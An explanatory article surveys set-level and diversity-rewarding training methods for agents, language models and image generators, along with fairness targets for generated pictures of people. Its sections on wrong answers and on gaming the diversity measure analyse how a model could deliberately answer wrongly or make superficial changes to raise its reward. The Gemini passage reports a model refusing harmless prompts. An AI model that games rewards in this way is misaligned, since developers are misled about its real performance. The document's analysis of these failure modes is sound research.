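They tested it mainly on BabyAI and MiniGrid, simulated grids of rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The agent makes eight attempts from the same state, and the algorithm forms four sets of four from them. It scores each set, subtracts the average of the four scores, and assigns the result to every attempt in the set. A standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then updates the policy. Two attempts count as different if they visit different sets of rooms. Diversity is the fraction of distinct attempts, or zero if all four visit the same rooms.

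The table gives success rates (in %) on 50 configurations of each task, averaged over three runs. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and the bonus rewards actions the agent has rarely tried.

| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with bonus | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
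| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

When Hamid and colleagues started the agents in unfamiliar rooms, the polychromic agent beat every baseline on all five tasks, scoring 60.6% on Goto against 41.3% for the best baseline. In a separate task, a small language model had to name triangles in a graph it couldn't see. The polychromic method found more distinct triangles than PPO, but slightly fewer of its answers were valid.

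All methods had the same budget of 136 attempts per round. But polychromic PPO both uses a set score and restarts attempts from states partway through a task, so the comparison with PPO doesn't show how much of the gain came from the set score. The restarts also limit where the method works, since many real environments can't be reset to an earlier state.

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, adapt the objective to language models. For each prompt they draw eight answers, form every possible subset of size k, and credit each answer with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. Suppose the answers are A, A and B, k is 2, and a subset's score is its number of distinct answers. The three subsets score 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.67, so their advantages are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. B appears in the two subsets with an advantage of 0.33, so it gets 0.33. Each A appears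 in one of those and in the subset with −0.67, so it gets −0.17. They too rule out leave-one-out because it breaks the shared credit, although their averaging also gives different answers different credit. They prove that this averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the set gradient, up to a constant factor.

A language model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) sorts the eight answers into clusters by reasoning strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of clusters it covers divided by k. The experiments compared Poly-EPO with two other methods for training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, scores each answer against the others for the same prompt. GRPO+DIV uses the same clusters as Poly-EPO but gives each answer its own bonus for belonging to a small cluster.

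Orney and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts was right. Both GRPO versions fell behind the untrained model from as few as 32 attempts, while Poly-EPO kept improving, with gains of up to 20%. GRPO+DIV uses the same information about clusters as Poly-EPO, so Poly-EPO's advantage over it must come from how it combines reward with variety. But Poly-EPO both multiplies the two and scores whole sets, and this comparison doesn't separate those effects.

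### SetPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, an ICML 2026 paper by a different group from PopAlign's, leave the ordinary reward alone and add a diversity term to it. A small embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, with negative values set to zero. Let $m_i$ be the average similarity of answer i to the others in the set. The diversity score and each answer's credit are

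$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1+m_i), \qquad s_i = D(S) - D(S_{-i}).$$

The method then adds $\lambda s_i$ to the GRPO advantage, where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The same addition works with GSPO and DAPO, two relatives of GRPO.

If identical outputs have similarity 1 and different outputs have similarity 0, D is −0.27 for {A, A, B}. It is 0 without one A and −0.69 without the B, so each A gets a credit of −0.27 and the B gets 0.42. A redundant answer lowers the average, so this score penalises repetition, which a count of distinct outputs does not. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that an answer's credit always falls when it becomes more similar to any other answer in the set.

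Leave-one-out credit is still unbiased for the diversity term on its own, because $D(S_{-i})$ depends only on the other answers. A plain policy gradient with $\lambda s_i$ therefore follows the gradient of λ times the expected diversity.

The guarantee no longer holds exactly in GRPO. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, which depends on the answer, so the baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero. *CREDO* (2026) makes this point about leave-one-out baselines generally, and adds that the argument behind the guarantee doesn't cover scores evaluated under a different policy. GRPO uses such scores whenever it takes several updates from one batch, and its limit on the size of each update adds a further distortion.

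GRPO also divides the reward part of the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but SetPO doesn't divide the diversity part. The balance between the two therefore varies from prompt to prompt. In a group of six answers, each right answer gets a reward advantage of 1 if three are right, and 2.24 if it is the only one. If all six are right, the reward advantage is zero and only diversity distinguishes them.

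The bonus is tiny in the main GRPO experiment, which used six answers per prompt and λ = 0.05. An answer gets the most credit, 0.20, when the other five are identical and it has nothing in common with them. The bonus is therefore at most 0.01.

Even so, the reported gains are large. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K and averaged accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using one answer at a time and five training runs.

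| Model | GRPO | SetPO+GRPO | GSPO | SetPO+GSPO | DAPO | SetPO+DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.4 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 53.8 |

On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the 7B model's accuracy was 15.4% with GRPO and 21.6% with SetPO. The paper's table lists the gain as 8.2 points, but the difference is 6.2. With a 32B model, the gain on the same benchmark was almost 5 points.

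It isn't obvious how such a small bonus produces these gains. Groups in which every answer is right may be part of the explanation, since the KL penalty is the only other influence on training there. The 7B model trained with GRPO solved 89% of the GSM8K test problems, and at that accuracy at least half of all groups of six would be entirely correct. DAPO discards such groups, and SetPO helped it less than it helped GRPO. But GSPO doesn't discard them and also gained only 2.7 points, so this can't be the full explanation.

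Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured variety directly in Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With seven answers per prompt in training, SetPO raised the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions on those problems from 2.3 to 3.5. With three answers per prompt, the number of problems rose from 321 to 403 and the average number of solutions from 2.1 to 3.2.

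### Group preferences for diffusion models

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO require the probability of each output the model samples. Image models usually generate with a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise into the same image. Its steps have no probabilities to raise or lower, so applying GRPO means adding random noise at each step. According to *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025), this gives worse images for the same computation and a weak learning signal.

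The paper's method, DGPO, learns from fresh samples without a policy gradient. The current model generates a group of images for one prompt, and a reward model scores each image separately. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives each image an advantage $A_i$. Images with positive advantages form the winning set $S_w$, and the rest form the losing set $S_l$. The loss is DPO's, with the log-ratios weighted by the size of each advantage:

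$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{y_i\in S_w}|A_i|\,h_\theta(x,y_i) - \sum_{y_i\in S_l}|A_i|\,h_\theta(x,y_i)\right]\right)\right].$$

Suppose four images have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the first image is compared with the other three. Because the advantages add up to zero, the two sides have equal total weight, and the term β log Z(x) cancels even though the sets differ in size.

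DGPO estimates the log-ratios from the finished images alone, as Diffusion-DPO does, so the images can come from any sampler. It adds the same noise to every image in the group, which reduces the variance of the comparison.

The table compares it with Flow-GRPO, which adds noise during sampling, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each row is a separate training run towards one goal.

| Training goal | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
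|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts and positions (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Legible text (accuracy) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO trained about 20 times faster overall, and nearly 30 times faster on GenEval. It also beat Diffusion-DPO on the text task. To save time, DGPO generates training images in a few steps, such as ten, which leaves flaws such as blur. Training therefore skips the lowest noise levels, where the model would learn to copy those flaws. When training included those levels, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse.

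DGPO's "group preference" comes from scoring images separately and sorting them by score. As with Diffusion LAIR, equally good images all get zero weight, however unbalanced the group is. The paper doesn't test this, but in principle one could replace the separate rewards with leave-one-out credits for balance. Training would then favor whichever kind of image was in the minority in each new group, and would reverse direction if that kind became the majority.

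### The cost of fresh sets

Every update needs at least k new outputs and a score for the set. GRPO already draws a group of outputs for each prompt, so language models trained with it need no extra sampling. SetPO's embedding model added less than 10% to the running time. Eight answers contain 70 subsets of four, but Poly-EPO clusters the answers only once and then scores each subset by counting.

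Images take longer to generate. *GDRO*, which also trains image models on group rewards, reports that generating samples takes up most of the training time, and avoids this by learning from images generated in advance. DGPO can also train on stored images, but it did notably worse with them than with fresh ones.

Stored samples have a further drawback when the goal is balance. The A/B model stops at an even split because its sets change as it improves. If the samples all came from the original 0.9/0.1 model, the reward would stay at 0.81 for a B and 0.01 for an A even after the model reached balance, so training would push it past an even split.

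### Wrong answers that raise the score

A set-level reward can keep weak outputs alive. Suppose a problem has one correct method, A, and a wrong one, B, that counts as a different strategy. Under Poly-EPO's score with k = 4, four correct answers earn 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Three correct answers and one wrong one earn 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability q, its expected score is

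$$0.5\,(1-q) - 0.25\,(1-q)^4,$$

which is highest at q = 0.21. A model that followed this objective to its maximum would deliberately answer wrongly about a fifth of the time. With the earlier rule, under which a uniform set has zero diversity, the figure is 37%.

Leave-one-out credit leads to the same optimum, so the score itself has to change. If it counted only distinct correct answers, the wrong method would add nothing and the best q would be zero.

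Both polychromic papers present credit for unsuccessful but unusual attempts as a benefit, and it can be one while a model is still searching for a solution. Orney and colleagues criticise additive bonuses because a wrong answer can no longer earn a positive advantage once accuracy is high (above 50% when λ = 0.5). But once the model can solve the problem, this limit seems a useful safeguard against reinforcing wrong answers.

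### Gaming the diversity measure

A model can also be rewarded for differences that don't matter. In BabyAI, a success after 40 steps earns a reward of 0.80, and one after 50 steps earns 0.75. Four successes through the same rooms have a polychromic score of zero. If one of the four includes a ten-step detour through an extra room, the average reward drops slightly to 0.79, but diversity rises to 0.5 and the score to 0.39. The results from unfamiliar starting points suggest that the agents learned more than detours, but the measure doesn't distinguish detours from new plans.

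SetPO's examples show the problem in text. Asked to make 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3, the trained model produced seven expressions, which Li, Zhang and colleagues present as a sign of diversity. Three add 9 to 54 in slightly different ways, and the other four add 18, 24 and 21 in different orders. If reordered sums count as separate solutions in the Countdown statistics, the rise from 2.3 to 3.5 may overstate the gain in distinct ideas. In another example, two solutions to a number theory problem set up the equations differently, but both then give the answer without carrying out the search they describe.

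Orney and colleagues instruct their judge to group answers by strategy and ignore tone and phrasing. This should help, but the same judge model supplies the reward and counts the strategies during training, so the rise in the number of strategies could partly reflect answers that this judge easily tells apart. The benchmark results are stronger evidence because a model can't improve them by rewording its answers.

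### Small sets and rare outputs

Credit from a small set is noisy even when it is unbiased. A model that already produces A and B equally often has nothing left to learn, but three quarters of its sets of three contain both outputs, and in those sets leave-one-out rewards whichever output happened to appear once. These updates cancel out over many sets, but in the meantime they move the model off balance.

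The opposite problem arises when an output almost never appears. At q = 0.1, 27% of sets of three contain both A and B, but at q = 0.001 only 0.3% do, and the remaining sets give almost no information about B. For pairs, the average gradient (again for B's log-odds) is 0.144 at q = 0.1 and 0.002 at q = 0.001, so learning starts about 70 times more slowly. For SDXL's images of engineers, a reward for mixed sets has no effect until the first woman appears. A developer could start with sets built from identity prompts, as in PopAlign, and switch to fresh samples once the model produces both kinds of output without those prompts.

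## Choosing which population to aim for

Every method described so far needs someone to say which population of outputs is better. This is obvious for random digits, but for pictures of people the developer has to choose the proportions, decide which prompts they apply to and find a way to count. PopAlign aims for a mix of genders and races on any prompt without identity words, and uses a classifier to count them.

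### Prompts that are not neutral

Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that rule. The prompt "The president of the United States" contains no identity words, but people disagree about whether it should produce pictures of women. Women can hold the office, but none had when the paper was written, so a picture of a female president could misrepresent the facts. "The president of the United States in the 1800s" is a clearer case because every president in that century was a man. Li and colleagues left such prompts out of their experiments.

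Set-level training can in principle handle these cases, because each comparison concerns a single prompt. For the president in the 1800s, the winning set can consist of ten men. Generalisation is harder. PopAlign's 300 training prompts all called for variety, so they included no examples of when to limit it. Li and colleagues tested prompts that state an identity, such as "female engineer", but not prompts that only imply one.

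Google had this problem with its Gemini app. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February 2024 that the company had paused the app's image generation after complaints about the race of historical figures. The images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024). The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players may well want a range. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

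Google paused the generation of images of people while it worked on the problem. Google's *New in Gemini* later announced that the feature would return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first for some subscribers and only in English. It mentions better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August.

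The episode shows what happens when a developer applies a target to the wrong prompts. It isn't evidence about set-level preference training, because Raghavan doesn't say how Google tuned the feature and many other methods could produce the same failure.

### Equal shares or real-world shares

Even when a prompt doesn't specify what kind of person to show, equal shares for each group are only one possible target. Smith and colleagues, who surveyed research on fairness in image models from 2022 to 2025, call this target demographic parity. They distinguish it from proportional representation, which matches real-world statistics. For American hairdressers, demographic parity means 50% women and proportional representation means about 92%. Performance parity, another notion of fairness, means that the model draws every group equally well.

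Current models often miss the real-world target too. Smith and colleagues cite Naik and Nushi, who found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. They also cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that women made up about 10% of engineers in generated pictures, compared with 25% in the training data. A developer who only wants the model to stop exaggerating the imbalance in its training data would aim for 25% women.

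Smith and colleagues find that researchers rarely defend the target they choose. They argue that neither equal shares nor real-world shares are automatically fair, and that a model that reaches a 50/50 split can still serve one group worse. The choice affects users, because studies in their survey suggest that pictures can change people's beliefs about a group's real make-up.

Any limit on how far a model may depart from its target has to account for sampling error. Suppose a model passes if between 45% and 55% of its images show women. A perfectly balanced model would fail about 27% of tests with 100 images, but only about 0.14% of tests with 1,000 images.

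### What the classifiers count

The classifier's list of categories becomes part of the target. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers struggled to tell some of their eight race categories apart. They merged them into four: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined category for white, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people. With equal shares, the combined category gets 25% of the images. PopAlign lists those three groups separately, so equal shares across its six categories would give them 50% in total. A model could also meet the four-category target without drawing any Latino people, if everyone in the combined category were white.

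Both projects use classifiers with two genders. Shen and colleagues note that non-binary identities are hard to represent visually and that no public datasets exist for doing so. Li and colleagues add that their method can only detect how a person looks, whereas gender and ethnic identity also depend on how people see themselves.

Classifier errors also shift the target. Suppose a classifier mistakes one woman in ten for a man and never makes the opposite mistake. If it counts 50% women in a model's outputs, the actual share is about 56%.

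Training can make such errors more common. When Shen and colleagues trained the network that removes noise from the image, it got better at misleading the classifier, which labeled some people as one gender when they looked like another to human viewers. Skin texture also got worse. They recommend instead training the part of the model that processes the prompt, so that the model changes the person it depicts rather than small details that affect the classifier.

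### Balanced totals with missing combinations

Even with a perfect classifier, totals can hide an imbalance. Suppose a model produces these 100 images of doctors:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Women | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a model draws equal numbers of white men and Black women, and no one else. Gender and race are each perfectly balanced, but there are no Black men or white women. PopAlign's evaluation scores gender and race separately, so if these were the only two races, this model would get the best possible score on both. Shen and colleagues also score the combinations of gender and race, using the difference in share between two groups, averaged over all pairs. On their scale, the model scores 0 for gender, 0 for race and 0.33 for the four combinations, for which the worst possible score is 0.5.

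If winning sets had this flaw, set-level training would reproduce it. At β′ = 1, with the original model's images as the losing ones, the optimum for PopAlign's bound has the same proportions as the winning images, including any proportions of zero. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their portraits by including one image for every combination of gender and race.

Including every combination of attributes in a set becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Two genders, four races and two age groups make 16 combinations, so a set needs at least 16 images to include them all. Smith and colleagues report that automated audits of combined attributes usually cover only gender and race.

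### Building a set by hand

People can judge attributes for which no classifier exists, such as whether a set of pictures of couples includes same-sex couples. Li and colleagues proposed their human-in-the-loop procedure for such attributes, with a person improving a set by swapping one image at a time.

They did not run it because finding qualified annotators and collecting enough data would have cost too much. If a prompt as skewed as "doctor" needs about 108 new images, as estimated earlier, one set for each of 300 such prompts would take about 32,000 judgements.

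Swapping one image at a time can also fail when two attributes matter. Suppose the set contains two white men and two Black women. Race and gender are each evenly split, so a person who looks only at those totals will stop there. Replacing a white man with a white woman would add a missing combination but leave three women and one man. Someone who rejects any swap that upsets a total can therefore never reach a set with all four combinations, so the person has to consider combinations from the start.

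### Training towards known proportions

If the developer already knows the right proportions, nobody needs to compare sets. Shen and colleagues train the model directly towards the chosen proportions with a distributional alignment loss.

At each step, the current model generates k images for one prompt, and a classifier gives each image a list of class probabilities $p_i$. The method then draws k class labels $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at random from the target distribution and matches them one-to-one with the images, so that the images need to change as little as possible overall:

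$$\min_{\rho}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| p_i - t_{\rho(i)} \big\|_2 ,$$

where ρ is the matching. Averaging over many draws of labels gives the probability that each image should belong to each class. The most probable class becomes the image's training label. The loss is the classifier's cross-entropy against these labels, and it skips any image whose label is too uncertain.

Suppose the target is half women and the classifier gives four images probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 of showing a woman. The first image gets the label "woman" if at least one of the four random labels is "woman", which has probability 15/16. The second gets it if at least two are, which has probability 11/16. The third requires at least three and the fourth requires all four, so both are more likely to get "man". The training labels are therefore woman, woman, man, man, and only the second image has to change.

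The second label is also fairly uncertain, at 0.69, so a strict cutoff would skip that image. This is reasonable, because a balanced model would produce exactly one woman in four images a quarter of the time. If the labels were fixed at two women and two men, the loss would penalize this chance variation.

Like a reward for mixed sets, this loss depends on the other images in the batch, so it can push towards women in one batch and towards men in another. Unlike reinforcement learning, it needs a differentiable classifier, and gradients must also pass back through the image generation process. Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient grows out of control because each denoising step affects all the later ones. In a test on a simpler goal, the loss did not fall in 1,000 iterations. Their fix ignores the effects of one step on another and gives every step equal weight. Additional loss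 terms keep faces realistic and each image close to what the original model would have generated from the same starting noise.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The table gives the average difference in share between groups. The last column gives the share of people aged about 40 or over, and the last model's target for this share was 25%.

| Training target | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined | Older people |
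|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 20.2% |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | not reported |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 14.7% |
| Gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 24.8% |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to about 58 to 42. Part of the remaining 0.16 is sampling noise, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with the 60 images per prompt that Shen and colleagues used to evaluate gender. The best of the four earlier methods they compared reached 0.47 for gender, and another increased the bias to 0.98. Shen and colleagues used separate classifiers for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk of rewarding a model for exploiting the training classifier's errors.

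Training improved only the attributes in the target. Training on race alone left gender at least as skewed as before, and training on gender and race reduced the share of older people. When age was added, the 25% target applied within each combination of gender and race, because the model could otherwise have met it by drawing young white women and old Black men.

The method also worked less well on unfamiliar prompts. On 40 more varied occupation prompts, such as one for an oil painting-style image of a philosopher reading, the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

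### Properties that are easier to compare than to specify

Direct matching requires a list of categories and a target share for each, which some properties don't have. Ten stories can resemble each other in plot, tone, character or ending, and nobody can say in advance what share each plot should have. But a reader who sees two sets of ten may still be able to tell which is more repetitive.

This is probably the best argument for collecting set-level preferences, but PopAlign and mDPO did not test it. In their balance experiments, they chose the categories beforehand and built the winning sets to match. Direct matching was therefore possible in principle, but neither included it as a baseline.

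Comparisons also have to show where the target lies. If a judge prefers a set with four women in ten to one with two, the developer learns that the share should be higher than two in ten, but not how much higher. The developer also needs comparisons from the other side of the target, such as five women against seven. The losses in PopAlign and mDPO can't make proper use of both kinds of comparison, as shown by the A/B example in which the losing sets were lopsided in both directions.

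A separate reward model could learn from such comparisons, since it can score a whole set and rank a mixed one highest. Li and colleagues describe training a neural network on judges' choices between sets and then using its scores for reinforcement learning, but only as a step in deriving their own loss. The reward model would still be affected by the judges' blind spots and the noise of small sets.

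### When people disagree about the target

So far, each prompt has had a single target. On political questions, people hold conflicting views, and a developer may want the model's answers to reflect how common each view is. Ordinary DPO exaggerates the majority view, for the same reason it magnified a slight preference for pictures of men.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, address this with Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). They use "belief" for how far a person agrees with a stance, and split the model's response into a belief $b$ and a text that expresses it:

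$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid b, x).$$

The first step calibrates the beliefs. The model starts each response with a token for a belief, such as "very bad job", and a KL divergence loss brings the probabilities of these tokens close to the proportions in a survey. The second step applies DPO to the text, given the belief. A critical response is preferred to a favourable one after "very bad job", and the preference is reversed after "very good job". The two preferences no longer conflict because they are conditioned on different beliefs.

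Yao and colleagues tested the method on questions from international opinion surveys, with responses written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the distance between the beliefs of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and those in the surveys. A distance of zero is a perfect match.

| Country | Fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
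| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO did much worse than plain fine-tuning. Almost all of GDPO's improvement in the spread of beliefs comes from the first step, since the second step was not effective at calibration by itself. The first step matches known proportions directly, as Shen and colleagues' method does, and does not compare sets.

The text matched the beliefs less well. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of this model's responses expressed the belief the model had just stated, although this was better than with fine-tuning or DPO. The spread of opinions readers see may therefore be further from the survey than the table suggests.

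Yao and colleagues also need data in which the beliefs are explicit, such as survey answers or, in a second experiment, star ratings on film reviews. Most preference datasets contain only the preferred and rejected texts. They suggest using software to infer the writer's stance in these datasets, but that would bring back the problem of classifier errors. Their method requires a separate model for each group of people.

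Matching the spread of views isn't always the right aim. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone's answer comes from the same distribution, the average value is 0.5 however often the model gives each response. A model that knows each user's type can give everyone their preferred response, which raises the average to 1. Someone asking for a recommendation may not need the whole spread of views, unlike someone asking what the public thinks.

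One method uses one comparison per person to learn different response probabilities for different groups of users. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of the satisfaction it would have got from the best single distribution for that group, compared with about 78% under a method that serves everyone from the same distribution. The developer has to define the groups before training, and the model needs information about which group each user belongs to.
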